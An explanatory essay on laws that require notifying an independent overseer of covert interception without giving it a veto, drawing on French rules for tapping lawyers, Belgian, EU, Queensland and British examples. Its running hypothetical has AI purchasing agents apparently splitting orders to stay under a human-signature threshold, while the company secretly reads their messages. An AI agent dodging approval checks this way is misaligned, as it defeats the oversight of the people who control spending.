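# Telling an independent overseer about covert monitoring without giving it a veto

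## What the two-part rule says

Covert interception is the reading or recording of communications without telling the participants. Many laws let it begin only once a judge or minister agrees. Some add a two-part rule: the operator must also tell an independent person about the interception, but that person cannot block it.

Suppose a company uses forty AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to do its purchasing. The agents message one another to divide up the work. Managers notice that many orders come in just under the amount that requires a human signature, and they suspect the agents are splitting large orders to avoid the check. The security team starts copying and reading the messages. The agents' instructions don't mention this monitoring. The law requires the company to tell an outside body about it, but the company doesn't have to wait for that body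 to agree.

The company is the operator here because it carries out the interception, and the agents are the target. The outside body is the overseer. The company sends it notice but doesn't need consent from anyone outside the company. If the law also required the company to get a government regulator's permission before reading any messages, the regulator would be an authorising body. The overseer and the regulator might receive the same letter, but only the regulator could prevent the company from starting to read the messages.

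### From no notice to a veto

If the company has no duty to tell the outside body that it is secretly reading messages, the body finds out only if someone leaks it or the company chooses to tell it. If the security team reads messages it had no reason to read, only the team knows.

Telling the overseer afterwards changes this a little. The company reads for a month and then writes to the overseer with the dates, the agents concerned and the reason. The overseer can do nothing about that month, but it can ask questions and notice if the company gives a different reason in its third letter than in its first. Real reports of this sort can be quite detailed. In Queensland, police and anti-corruption officers must send a sworn report to an official called the Public Interest Monitor once a surveillance warrant expires. The Queensland Public Interest Monitor's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists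 five breaches of warrant conditions, including a device that kept recording for 3 minutes and 37 seconds after its warrant expired.

With notice beforehand, the overseer receives the letter the day before the reading starts. It still cannot stop the reading, but the company has to write down its reasons before it knows what the messages contain. This makes it harder for the company to invent a better reason later, and the overseer can compare the plan with what the company then does. In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of how governments structure their secrets, Pozen (2010) considers reporting duties particularly useful when they require advance notice and specify in detail what officials must disclose. He also points out that notice is one-way communication. Consultation is more intrusive, because officials have to explain and defend a plan to outsiders while they are still forming it.

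A right to be heard gives the overseer a voice of that kind, but someone has to hear it. In the company's case, that is the regulator. The overseer might tell the regulator that the company wants to read the messages of all forty agents when only six of them place orders. The regulator may then limit the permission to those six, but it doesn't have to.

Queensland's Public Interest Monitor gives some idea of how much an overseer can achieve without a veto. In 2024-25 it made written submissions on every application for a surveillance device warrant, but only a judge or magistrate could grant one. Police obtained 61 such warrants and the state's Crime and Corruption Commission obtained eight. The Monitor opposed two applications outright. The applicant abandoned one, and the court granted the other. Much of the Monitor's work happened before the hearing, when it raised problems with the agencies'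 lawyers, who usually changed the draft warrant or the supporting material. Several warrants were also issued with altered conditions after the Monitor objected. The Monitor gives no exact count of these changes, so it is hard to know how much they mattered.

French intelligence surveillance works similarly, with the Prime Minister in the judge's place. He authorises each measure after an independent commission, the CNCTR, has given its opinion. The CNCTR (2025) reports that it received 835,744 requests in its first ten years and gave about 7,400 unfavourable opinions, a little under 1 per cent. The share fell from 2 per cent in 2016 to 0.4 per cent in 2025. The intelligence services may have learned what the commission would accept, or the commission may have become easier to satisfy, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation. Such an opinion carries more weight if the person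 who overrides it has to answer it. The version of the French code that the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes, which has since changed in part, required the Prime Minister to state why he had authorised a measure against the commission's opinion.

A right to contest lets the overseer ask a court, after the decision is made, to end the reading or to bar the company from using what it has already read. The Swedish Government's *Hemliga tvångsmedel* (2003), a bill on secret investigative measures, proposed giving this kind of power to a "public representative". The representative would see all the material before the court in cases of wiretapping or hidden cameras, and could appeal against the court's decision. If the company may keep reading during the appeal, a win for the overseer may come too late to be of use, but requiring the company to stop in the meantime in effect gives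 the overseer a temporary veto.

An overseer with a full veto can stop the reading from beginning or continuing, which in effect makes it an authorising body. Judicial Commissioners have roughly this power over interception warrants under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. A commissioner reviews whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, then approves or refuses it. Even a veto can be open to appeal. Under the Act's provisions on hacking into equipment, a commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the person who issued it may ask the chief commissioner to decide instead.

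The two-part rule covers everything between the two ends of this scale. Its simplest form is notice alone, but a rule that adds a right to be heard or to contest still counts, because someone other than the overseer makes the final decision. The company's case also shows that these added rights depend on other bodies. Notice needs only an operator and an overseer, while a right to be heard also needs an authorising body, and a right to contest needs a court or something like one. Where no such body exists, a lawmaker who wants to give the overseer more than notice has to create one or grant a veto.

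### Warrants, later notice and inspections

People most readily confuse notice with a judge's warrant, since in both cases the operator explains itself to an independent person in secret. But a judge who objects withholds the warrant, while an overseer under a two-part rule writes a letter of complaint. One procedure can include both a warrant and notice. The French rule on tapping lawyers' lines combines a judge's consent with notice to the profession. In the Australian state of Victoria, officers apply to the Supreme Court for most surveillance device warrants, and the state's own Public Interest Monitor may make submissions on the application, according to Integrity Oversight Victoria's *Surveillance Devices Report No 2 for 2023-24* (2025).

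The distinction between notifying an overseer and needing its approval is somewhat less clear in emergencies. The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Hemliga tvångsmedel* (2022), a guide for prosecutors, explains that a prosecutor may authorise most secret measures alone if waiting for the court would defeat their purpose, and must then report the decision to the court without delay. For a day or so, the court only receives notice. But unlike an overseer with notice alone, it can cancel the measure, and if it finds that there were no grounds, investigators may not use the material to the disadvantage of anyone it concerns.

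Notifying the target later is different from notifying an overseer. Suppose the company tells its agents in May that it read their messages in March. The agents know what their own messages meant and may be able to show that the company misread them, which an outside body often cannot do. But telling them ends the secrecy, so an operator will want to wait until the reading has served its purpose. The operator can notify an overseer on the first day, because the target still knows nothing. Some countries offer a partial measure to people who suspect surveillance. In Sweden, for example, an oversight commission will check whether the authorities used secret measures against a person and whether they did so lawfully, but only if that person asks.

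Another form of oversight is periodic inspection of records. The Victorian Inspectorate, in *Integrity body inspections*, describes compliance officers who inspect in person the records of bodies that may use surveillance and interception warrants, mainly to check that those bodies keep the records and file the reports the law requires. An inspector who checks only a sample may miss a particular interception, whereas a two-part rule requires a separate notice for each interception it covers. But the operator may fail to send a notice, and an overseer that wasn't expecting one is unlikely to realize it is missing. An inspector can catch the omission by finding a log of intercepted messages with no matching notice. Each method can therefore catch what the other misses, and the Queensland Public Interest Monitor uses both. It takes part in each warrant application and also inspects police records,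 reporting to the minister every six months.

### Who the overseer is and what the target knows

Two rules that give their overseers identical powers can still work quite differently if the overseers serve different interests. A neutral overseer does not take sides. The Victorian Government's *Office of the Public Interest Monitor* describes an official who tests whether the information behind a warrant application is sufficient and who represents the public interest at the hearing. The public interest includes catching criminals, so such a monitor may well conclude that the police are right. A representative overseer acts for the people whom the interception affects. If the invented company were reading the messages of human buyers, their trade union would be the obvious representative. Its forty purchasing agents have no such representative, so a rule that called for one would first have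 to specify who that was.

Sweden's public representative falls between a neutral monitor and a union. The Swedish Government gave the office the job of protecting individuals' privacy interests, which is narrower than protecting the public interest. But a court appoints the representative, and the target neither chooses nor instructs them.

The choice of overseer affects what notice can achieve. Pozen argues that the kinds of people who know a secret matter as well as their number. He imagines a plot inside the CIA to assassinate a foreign leader. Letting more intelligence officers know would change little, because they share a background and a habit of secrecy. A handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, since their main job is to enforce the law and they could take their objections to other officials. Similarly, if the company's overseer consists of former members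 of its own security team, they may see nothing in the letter to question.

The target and the public can also know more or less about the monitoring. The company might tell every agent in its instructions that staff may read its messages at any time, but never reveal when they do. Or it might hide the whole practice. Pozen, building on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them, and deep when they don't know there is anything to know. He treats these as the ends of a continuum. A secret can also be shallow for one audience and deep for another. For example, the company could publish its monitoring policy for customers but leave it out of everything the agents process.

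Under Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, surveillance is covert only if the operator means to keep its subjects "unaware that it is or may be taking place". The government's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* uses the same test. By that test, the company that warns its agents in general terms is probably not acting covertly. It is acting covertly under a wider definition, which covers any monitoring where the target doesn't know that someone is reading its messages now. The wider definition is more useful for comparing rules, because a general warning doesn't tell the target when it is being monitored.

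A disclosure can be too general to be informative. Pozen observes that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. "We monitor our systems for security" is true of nearly every company, and neither the agents nor the public would learn from it that anyone reads the messages. He suggests that governments disclose the types of activity they undertake, with the reasons and legal authority, and keep particular instances secret. For the company, that would mean announcing that it reads messages between agents, on what grounds and under which rule. If it announces nothing, the overseer may be the only outsider who knows that the practice exists, and outside scrutiny would then depend on the overseer alone.

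### Why tell, and why not let them refuse

The two halves of the rule need separate defences. One must explain why the company should tell anyone about the monitoring, and the other why it should then be free to continue without their agreement. An argument for one half can easily undermine the other. If outsiders are good at spotting abuse, that is a reason to inform the overseer, but it also looks like a reason to let the overseer stop the abuse. If the overseer might take the agents' side, the company has a reason to deny it a veto, but also a reason not to tell it, since it might warn the agents. A defence of the whole rule has to describe an overseer that the company can trust with the secret but that still should not have the power to decide.

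## Consent from a judge, notice to the profession: the French rule on tapping lawyers

Under French criminal procedure, when a judge orders a tap on a lawyer's telephone, the head of the local bar (the *bâtonnier*) knows about it but the lawyer does not. The *bâtonnier* cannot stop the tap or challenge it in court.

Article 100-7 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure bars interception on the line of a lawyer's office or home "without the president of the bar being informed by the investigating judge", according to an unofficial translation on the website French Business Law. An investigating judge is a magistrate who directs the police in a serious or complex case but doesn't try the defendant. To tap a member of parliament, this judge must inform the president of the member's chamber, much as a British proposal would involve the Speaker. If the line belongs to a judge or prosecutor, either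 the first president or the chief prosecutor of their court must be told, but the article doesn't specify by whom.

Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon thinks a lawyer is helping a client launder money. She asks the public prosecutor for an opinion and then sends a reasoned request for a tap to a second magistrate, the liberty and custody judge, who isn't running the inquiry. He may agree only if there are plausible reasons to suspect the lawyer of taking part in the offence under investigation or a connected one, and if the tap is proportionate to the seriousness of the case. If he signs the order, the investigating judge informs the head of the Lyon bar and the police carry out the tap.

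The liberty and custody judge authorises the tap, while the head of the bar, as overseer, only receives notice. Article 100-7 doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a letter with the lawyer's name and telephone number would probably be enough. Only taps on lawyers need a second judge's approval. In the same kind of inquiry, the investigating judge can decide alone to tap a member of parliament, and the only person outside the inquiry whom Article 100-7 then requires her to tell is the president of the chamber.

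### If nobody tells the head of the bar

The formalities of Article 100-7 apply "on pain of nullity", so a court can annul the interception if the investigating judge never informed the head of the bar. The transcripts are then removed from the case file, and nobody may use them as evidence against the parties. The police in Lyon might therefore be unable to use a recording of the lawyer explaining how to move the money.

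The threat of nullity also makes a missing notice easier to catch. The defendant's lawyers will read the file, and they have a strong reason to check whether the judge sent the notice, because its absence could get the most damaging evidence in the case thrown out, so the head of the bar doesn't have to discover the omission. The sanction is harsh and may benefit a guilty person, but a judge can avoid it by sending the notice.

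Nullity is much less useful when there is no prosecution. If the police listen for four months, hear nothing of interest and charge nobody, no defence lawyer ever opens the file. The head of the bar may then never learn of the tap, and the threat of nullity gives an investigating judge little reason to give notice of it.

### What the reforms of 2016 and 2021 changed

Article 100-7 has had the same wording since 2004, when Parliament added judges and prosecutors. The later reforms concern consent.

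Until March 2022 the investigating judge who wanted the evidence could decide alone to tap a lawyer, which left the head of the bar as the only outsider. At one stage, a 2016 bill on organised crime and terrorism gave the decision to the liberty and custody judge, as a committee amendment at the Assemblée nationale shows, but this change didn't become law. The ministère de la Justice's *Loi pour la confiance dans l'institution judiciaire définitivement adoptée par le Parlement* includes a table comparing the rules before and after the 2021 reform, which still lists the investigating judge as the decision-maker under the old rules. The 2016 law did limit the total length of a tap to one year, or two years for organised crime.

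The law of 22 December 2021 brought in the second judge. According to the ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire présentant les dispositions de la loi n° 2021-1729* (2022), which instructs prosecutors on the reform, legislators wanted someone outside the investigation to examine every measure that could breach a lawyer's secrecy. The law also wrote into the code a protection that previously came from court decisions, under which investigators may tap a lawyer's line only if they suspect that lawyer. It extended the ban on transcribing calls to cover advice to a client who expects a prosecution, even if no case has begun.

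The reform also created a second duty of notice. Investigators who want a lawyer's connection data, the records of when, where and with whom the lawyer communicated, now need an order from the liberty and custody judge and must inform the head of the bar. Here too, failure to do so means nullity. Before 2021, according to the ministry, the code had no safeguard for these records. Parliament could have left the code unchanged, since the Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, repeated in a ruling on lawyers' itemised telephone bills that no constitutional provision specifically protects the secrecy of lawyers' communications.

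The article will soon have a new number because the whole code has been rewritten. The government issued the new code by ordinance on 19 November 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2029, although a bill that the Conseil d'État has reviewed would allow a delay until September 2030. Parliament ordered the rewriting in *Loi n° 2023-1059 du 20 novembre 2023* (Journal officiel, 2023) on condition that the substance of the law stayed the same, with limited exceptions, so the duty to notify should survive.

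### More power over a search than over a tap

The head of the bar can do much more when investigators search a lawyer's office. A magistrate must carry out the search in person, with the head of the bar or a delegate present. Only the two of them may look through documents before the magistrate seizes any. If the head of the bar objects to a seizure, the magistrate seals the document and sends it to the liberty and custody judge, who hears both sides and decides whether it goes into the case file or back to the lawyer. Since the 2021 reform the losing side has had 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal suspends the decision. The head of the bar can therefore contest a seizure but not veto it, because a judge has the last word and the rest of the search continues.

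Some of the difference comes from secrecy. A lawyer whose office is being searched knows about the search, whereas a tap is worthless once the lawyer hears of it. That is a good reason to keep the lawyer out of any dispute over a tap, but a weaker reason to keep out the head of the bar, who already knows about it. The tap's existence is only a small part of the secret, though. To contest a particular call, the head of the bar would have to hear it or read a transcript, and would learn what the client said and what investigators were looking for.

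Cherki, Carrey-Conte and other members of the National Assembly (2016) tried to close the gap with *Amendement n° 177*, which proposed a hearing before each tap. The head of the bar could have argued against the tap before the president of the local court, and could have appealed, but to the same court president who had made the decision. The Assembly rejected the amendment. Neither notice nor a ban on transcription prevents another problem its sponsors raised: police officers and technicians hear all of the lawyer's calls, and investigators can use what they hear even if nobody writes it down.

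*Amendement n° CL177* (Gosselin, Corneloup and colleagues, 2023) was narrower. It would have let the head of the bar oppose the transcription of a call in the same way as the seizure of a document, and the police could have kept listening while a judge decided. It failed too, as did *Amendement n° CL501* (Acquaviva, Molac and Castellani, 2023), which would have banned intercepting and recording a client's defence calls as well as transcribing them. It is hard to see how the police could have obeyed a ban on recording, since somebody has to listen to a call to find out that it concerns the client's defence.

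The Conseil national des barreaux, the national body that represents French lawyers, returned to the subject in July 2025. Its *Rapport sur la nécessité de renforcer le secret professionnel de l'avocat* (2025) proposes redrafting Article 100-7 to give the head of the bar the same powers over a tap as over a search, from the moment of notice. The redraft would also raise the level of suspicion a judge needs from "plausible reasons" to serious and consistent evidence. The council worries that the lower standard lets a judge order a tap in the hope of finding the evidence that should have justified it.

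The redraft also has a more awkward clause, under which only a magistrate could carry out the interception, and only with the head of the bar or a delegate present. A tap can last for months, whereas a search may be over in a day. If the clause requires both people to be there whenever someone listens, they could spend weeks waiting for calls. A head of the bar who stayed away could also prevent the police from listening, which would come close to a veto. The proposal on contesting calls doesn't need this clause. When the European Court of Human Rights examined French tapping law in 2016, the provisions it quoted already required investigators to keep recordings under seal, so a judge could examine a disputed call before anyone transcribed it.

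### When a lawyer calls a tapped client

Whether Article 100-7 requires notice depends on whose line the police are tapping. If they tap a client's line and the client's lawyer calls, no notice is due, even if they record the same conversation they would have heard by tapping the lawyer's line.

An investigating judge suspected that a meat supplier to the restaurant chain Buffalo Grill had broken the embargo on British beef during the mad cow crisis, and ordered a tap on the telephone of the chain's chief executive, Christian Picart. In December 2002 the tap recorded a call from Tania Crasnianski, a junior colleague of the Paris lawyer Jean-Pierre Versini-Campinchi. She had just visited two of Picart's associates in police custody, and she told him what the police had asked them, although the law forbade lawyers to disclose their interviews with detainees while custody lasted.

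The head of the Paris bar received the transcript more than two months later, from a chief prosecutor who wanted disciplinary proceedings against the two lawyers. The bar council gave Crasnianski a suspended one-year ban from practice. Versini-Campinchi, whose instructions she had followed, received a two-year ban with 21 months suspended. The council nevertheless deplored how routinely the police recorded lawyers through their clients. It complained that officers sorted the material with no competence to decide what secrecy covered, and that any check came only after the transcripts were in the file.

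The two lawyers took the case to Strasbourg and argued, among other things, that nobody had notified the head of the bar of the interception. A French appeal court had already held that Article 100-7 didn't apply, because the tapped line was Picart's. The French government added that any tapped person might call a lawyer, so it would have to notify the bar of every tap in the country. In *Affaire Versini-Campinchi et Crasnianski c. France* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that France had not violated Crasnianski's right to respect for her private life and correspondence. It declared Versini-Campinchi's complaint inadmissible because he had brought it too late.

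The court relied on other safeguards. A judge had ordered and supervised the tap, and a French court had reviewed the transcripts in Picart's case and annulled one that concerned his defence. Crasnianski had also been able to challenge the legality of her transcript before the disciplinary bodies. French courts allowed transcription of a call like hers only if its content suggested that the lawyer had committed an offence, and only if transcribing it didn't harm the client's defence. The judges thought this exception was narrow enough to prevent abuse.

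The ruling protects other lawyers less than it might seem to. Crasnianski was not a party to Picart's case and could not ask the investigating chamber, the court that reviews such evidence, to annul the transcript. She got a hearing because the bar prosecuted her. A lawyer whose call the police record and use only as a lead might never get one. Two months before the Strasbourg ruling, the Cour de cassation (2016) had confirmed that courts should annul the transcript of a call on someone else's line if there is no sign that the lawyer took part in an offence, but someone must still request the annulment.

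The government's objection is convincing against notice before every tap, but less so against notice once a lawyer's voice turns up on a recording. The police must already decide at that point whether they may transcribe the call, and the investigating judge could write to the head of the bar the same day. Such letters would come after the intrusion, but they would let the head of the bar see how often lawyers are recorded and whether one client's lawyer appears repeatedly.

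French proposals have mostly tried to intervene earlier. *Amendement n° 144* (Tourret, Schwartzenberg and colleagues, 2016) would have prohibited incidental interceptions unless there was already serious evidence against the lawyer and no other way to prove the offence. In those cases, the head of the bar would have taken part in a hearing before the interception. But nobody can hold a hearing before an incidental interception, because nobody knows the call is coming. The sponsors withdrew the amendment, and a committee rejected an almost identical text. The Conseil national des barreaux now suggests a national register where lawyers could list their telephone numbers and email addresses as protected. Police software might then flag a lawyer's number before an officer listened.

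### The Sarkozy calls

A register would have been of little use in the best-known French case, because a lawyer who uses a telephone in someone else's name is unlikely to list it. In 2013 investigating judges looking into claims that Libya had helped finance Nicolas Sarkozy's 2007 presidential campaign ordered taps on his telephones. In early 2014 they found that he was also talking to his lawyer, Thierry Herzog, on a telephone registered under the name Paul Bismuth, so they tapped that line as well.

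The calls led to a separate prosecution. The courts found that Sarkozy and Herzog had sought inside information from a senior magistrate, Gilbert Azibert, about one of Sarkozy's appeals, in return for help getting him a post in Monaco. They convicted all three men of corruption and influence peddling, and the Cour de cassation made the convictions final in December 2024.

The judges were tapping Sarkozy's lines, so Article 100-7 didn't require them to tell the head of the Paris bar. The bar protested in a March 2014 statement, which Straumann put to the justice minister in *Question écrite n° 52181*. The bar accepted that judges may tap a lawyer they suspect of an offence, but objected to their using a tap ordered for another purpose to collect information about a lawyer nobody had suspected when the tap began.

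If the judges had needed evidence against Herzog before they could listen to him, they would probably never have found the offence. But the same method exposes the conversations of every lawyer whose client is under investigation, and most of those lawyers have done nothing wrong. The Cour de cassation ruled on the calls on 22 March 2016. As the ministère de la Justice summarises those rulings, a conversation seemed to have no protection if the client was not yet in custody or formally a suspect in the case and the lawyer was therefore not conducting a defence. The 2021 reform protects more of these conversations, but the Conseil national des barreaux complains that four further rulings in March 2025 again limited secrecy strictly to the rights of the defence.

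With later notice, the head of the bar would have learned in early 2014 that judges were recording a lawyer through his client. Under Article 100-7 he could not have acted on that knowledge, but with a right to contest, he could have asked a judge to rule on the calls then, about two years before the Cour de cassation did.

Opponents of notice fear that its recipient will warn the target. Prosecutors suspected that someone had told Sarkozy and Herzog about the tap on the Bismuth line, and opened an inquiry in 2014. They closed it in 2019 without identifying anyone. The law had not required notice of that tap, so the episode doesn't show whether heads of the bar would keep a tap secret. During the inquiry, investigators went through several lawyers' call records without having to notify the bar, which the law now requires.

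### When the head of the bar is the target

The police may want to tap the person who should receive the notice. The Conseil national des barreaux considers it obvious that a judge cannot then send that person the notice, since it would reveal the tap to its target. But Article 100-7 doesn't name anyone else to notify. A judge who tells nobody risks nullity, and one who tells a deputy can't be sure that a court will accept the substitute.

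The council proposes that the judge inform the most senior *bâtonnier* on the bar's governing council or, if there is none, its longest-serving member. This would be a simple solution. The code already requires that the president of the local court receive advance notice of a search at the office or home of the head of the bar. For judges and prosecutors, Article 100-7 names two possible recipients, so if one is the target, the other can receive the notice. It provides no substitute for the president of a parliamentary chamber.

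A tap on someone else's line can also record a head of the bar, since lawyers in trouble call their bar for advice. A private member's bill at the Assemblée nationale criticised an appeal court for not annulling the interception of calls between Herzog and the head of his bar. *Amendement n° 274* (Houillon, 2016) would have banned the transcription of conversations that a head of the bar holds in that role, but nobody moved it in the chamber.

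### Notice that comes late

French officials and the legal profession disagree about when the head of the bar learns of a tap. In her ministry's December 2015 answer to Straumann, the justice minister said that investigators may tap a lawyer's line only after informing the head of the bar. The government told the Strasbourg court the same thing. The Conseil national des barreaux reports that in practice a magistrate takes the decision, the police carry it out, and the head of the bar hears about it afterwards "in unsatisfactory conditions". It gives no figures or examples, so it's unclear how late the notice normally comes.

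The wording supports the officials' account, though not decisively. A rule that no interception may take place "without" the head of the bar being informed reads most naturally as a condition that the judge must meet first. But Article 100-7 doesn't contain the word "beforehand", which the drafters used in the rule on searching the bar's own premises. Both accounts may be right if the law requires prior notice and some judges send it late.

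A week's delay makes little practical difference to a head of the bar who has no power to act during that week, but it could matter a good deal to the defendant, who might argue that everything the police recorded before the letter arrived is void. It would also matter under the council's proposals, because the new right to contest would begin only with the notice. An investigating judge who wanted to avoid a challenge during the first week would have a reason to delay the letter, so a right to contest needs a fixed deadline for notice.

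### Belgium and the EU's AI Act

Belgium's 1998 law on the intelligence services, as amended in 2010, is more explicit about timing. A service that wants to tap a lawyer, doctor or journalist needs the agreement of a commission of three magistrates. The commission's president must then inform the president of the relevant professional body (for a journalist, the professional journalists' association) before the tap begins. The recipient commits an offence by revealing this information. Because the notice comes from the commission, the intelligence service cannot omit or delay it.

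Belgium's ordinary criminal procedure is closer to the French rule. An investigating judge must tell the head of the bar about a tap on a lawyer, and a representative of the medical profession's governing body about a tap on a doctor. The rule doesn't cover journalists. Belgian procedure also allows a tap on a lawyer who is not a suspect, if specific facts suggest that suspects are using the lawyer's telephone or premises. French law, by contrast, has required suspicion of the lawyer since 2022.

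The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 separates consent from notice in a similar way for live biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in street camera images. Article 5 bans the police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a specific terrorist attack. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses. Each use needs permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, the police may start first but must ask within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

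The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the national data protection authority must also receive notice of each use. Article 5 gives neither a say in whether the police may proceed. It sets no deadline for the notice, and the notice must leave out sensitive operational data, so these authorities may learn little about any single use. But they see uses from across the country and report on them each year to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures. The head of a French bar is told only about taps on lawyers in that bar, and Article 100-7 doesn't require anyone to count the taps.

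Article 5 is also less strict about a missing notice. A French defendant can ask a court to throw out a recording because nobody told the head of the bar. Article 5 requires the police to delete what they collected if the authorising body refuses permission, but it does not require deletion if the other two authorities were not notified. Unless national law covers this case, a court may have to decide whether the police can still use the evidence.

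## Why tell anyone: the British debate on notifying the Speaker

In 2016, during the passage of the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain considered a version of the French rule on tapping members of parliament. Several parliamentarians wanted ministers to involve the Speaker, the nonpartisan MP who chairs the House of Commons, before intercepting another MP's communications. The Act gives the Speaker no such role, but during the debate supporters and opponents had to explain what good or harm it would do to tell someone.

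The argument for telling someone runs roughly as follows:

1. People who don't know that someone is intercepting their communications can't complain about it.
2. If nobody complains, misuse is likely to go unchecked.
3. An outsider who knows about the interception can make some of the complaints the target would have made.
4. Officials who have to explain an interception to that outsider will attempt fewer bad ones.

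An overseer might therefore be worth telling even if it never complained, provided officials behaved better because they expected to face it.

### The missing complaint

The European Court of Human Rights used much of this reasoning in *Klass and Others v Germany* (1978). The applicants challenged a German law that let the authorities open letters and listen to telephone calls to protect the state. The government told the court that it had never put any of them under surveillance, which would normally have been a serious obstacle because the court expects applicants to show that a law has been used against them. But people cannot show that a secret measure was used against them if they don't know about it, so the judges let the case go ahead. They reasoned that the right to respect for private life and correspondence could lose most of its value if surveillance stayed unknown and therefore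 "unchallengeable".

The court held that the review procedures must themselves provide "adequate and equivalent guarantees" of targets' rights, because targets cannot take part in any review while the surveillance lasts. It did not require Germany to tell every target, since the surveillance depended on secrecy and even a letter sent years later might expose an agent or spoil a long investigation.

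Russian law shows what can happen when no overseer is told about monitoring. Prosecutors could inspect counter-intelligence interceptions by the FSB, the domestic security service, only after an individual had complained. Russia never notified people that it had intercepted their communications, so they were unlikely to complain, and the European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015) that these interceptions in practice escaped the prosecutors altogether. Zakharov's own claim had failed in the Russian courts because he couldn't prove that anyone had tapped his telephone. An inspector couldn't easily have found the evidence for him either, because mobile operators had to give the security services direct access to all calls through equipment that was not allowed to log interceptions.

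Misuse can come to light without a complaint from someone who was notified. Inspectors sometimes find it in the records, if any were kept. In Britain, anyone who suspects interception can also apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Strasbourg court accepted in the earlier case *Kennedy v United Kingdom* that this made up for the lack of notice to targets. Two Green parliamentarians, Caroline Lucas and Baroness Jones, took a case about parliamentary surveillance to the tribunal. But the tribunal only helps people who already suspect interception, and targets have no reason to suspect it if it is done competently.

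### What the outsider can do with the knowledge

In Zakharov's case, the court also considered it an important safeguard to require the police to show their authorisation to the telephone company. Russia had no such requirement. The judges thought a system that let officers listen without showing an authorisation to the company "or to anyone else" was particularly prone to abuse. A telephone company can't tell whether a tap is justified, only whether a judge has signed something. That check is still useful because an officer who wanted to listen to his former wife would have to forge a court order, whereas in Russia he might be able to listen without one.

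A telephone company can also refuse to connect an officer who arrives without the document, so it has more power than notice alone would give it. The outsiders in the German case did too. The minister reported every month to an independent body, the G 10 Commission, on the measures he had ordered, and in practice he usually sought its consent beforehand. If the commission found a measure illegal or unnecessary, he had to end it immediately. A board of five members of parliament, some from the opposition, received a report at least every six months. The European Court of Human Rights approved these arrangements partly because the two bodies had enough power to exercise "effective and continuous control".

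The two judgments are therefore good support for the claim that somebody outside the operation must know about it, but much weaker support for telling an outsider who has no power to act, because the outsiders the court trusted could act on what they learned.

### What MPs had before 2016

British MPs had relied for fifty years on the Wilson doctrine. Prime minister Harold Wilson announced in 1966 that, as a general policy, the government would not tap MPs' telephones. If that policy changed, the prime minister would tell the House at a time of his own choosing, once national security allowed.

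This never worked as a duty of notice, though it looks like one. In the July 2016 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Beith said that, as far as he could see, no prime minister had ever made such a statement. Lord Keen, speaking for the government, agreed that only a change in the general policy would call for one. He said that requiring ministers to announce each use of their powers would defeat the purpose of having them. That is hard to dispute, since an announcement to the House of Commons would reach the MP whose telephone was tapped. The Speaker, however, could know about a tap without the MP finding out.

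The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2016), published on 2 June, took up this possibility. The committee of MPs and peers didn't think it enough for ministers to consult the prime minister. According to Scottish Legal News' *Human rights committee calls for removal of lawyer-client spying clause*, the committee wanted the Speaker to be told of a decision to intercept an MP's communications early enough to be heard, if the Speaker wished, by the Judicial Commissioner reviewing it. The commissioner would still have made the decision. The House of Lords, the devolved legislatures and the European Parliament would have had the same protection through their own presiding officers.

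Baroness Jones quoted the committee's warning that the bill did "not eliminate the risk of a partisan motivation, whether real or apparent". She had some experience of this, because the police had put her on a database of domestic extremists while she was an elected politician and a member of the authority that oversaw the police. Lord Beith mentioned another danger, that a whistleblower might write to an MP about wrongdoing inside the organisation that was reading the MP's letters.

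Four days after the committee's report, the Conservative MP Sir Edward Leigh proposed an amendment in the Commons that would have made the Secretary of State consult the Speaker before deciding to issue a warrant covering an MP's communications (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Edward Leigh contributions to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, 2016). Under the committee's plan, the Speaker would instead have addressed a judge after the minister had decided. Leigh had confidence in the ministers of the day but was thinking of a future prime minister who, in a crisis like the Vietnam or Iraq wars, might want to know what a troublesome MP was saying.

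David Davis, another Conservative, then argued that having to tell the Speaker would act as a deterrent. A Home Secretary and a prime minister might discuss an "uncomfortable" opposition MP with each other without embarrassment, he said, but they would feel some about raising it with the Speaker. This is plausible, because a minister would have to give a reason that made sense to someone outside the government. But Davis had no evidence of the size of the effect, and his one example didn't support his argument. When the police searched the parliamentary office of the MP Damian Green in 2008, they had approached the Speaker of the day. Davis admitted that this "ended in tears", and having to approach the Speaker hadn't deterred the police. Embarrassment may also discourage justified interceptions. A minister with good evidence that an MP was selling secrets might hesitate to put it before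 the MP's own presiding officer.

### A reply to a stronger proposal

Robert Buckland, the Solicitor General, answered Leigh for the government that involving the Speaker "in approving a particular warrantry process or not" would risk confusing executive action with the role of the legislature. MPs can question a prime minister about a decision or summon him to the House to explain it. They might have to raise a point of order to challenge a decision by the Speaker, and Buckland doubted that such a challenge would suit the office. Alex Chalk, a Conservative MP, added that if the judgment turned out to be wrong, the public would blame the Speaker when it ought to blame ministers.

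Leigh's amendment required consultation, but Buckland argued against it as if it required approval. Leigh had partly invited this reading. Later in his speech he hoped that the Speaker could say, "Yes. This is a matter of national security", and he was confident that any Speaker could "take an informed decision". In practice, consultation could have come close to a veto, because a minister who consulted the Speaker hoping for a yes would find it awkward to proceed after a no, especially if the refusal might one day become public.

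Most of Buckland's reply no longer applies if the Speaker is only notified. The Speaker would receive a letter but make no decision for MPs to challenge, and ministers alone would answer for the interception. Part of Chalk's worry remains. If a newspaper revealed that ministers had tapped an opposition MP for party advantage, and that the Speaker had known, MPs would ask why the Speaker had kept quiet. The Speaker could truthfully reply that they had no legal power to stop it, but that would not satisfy every MP.

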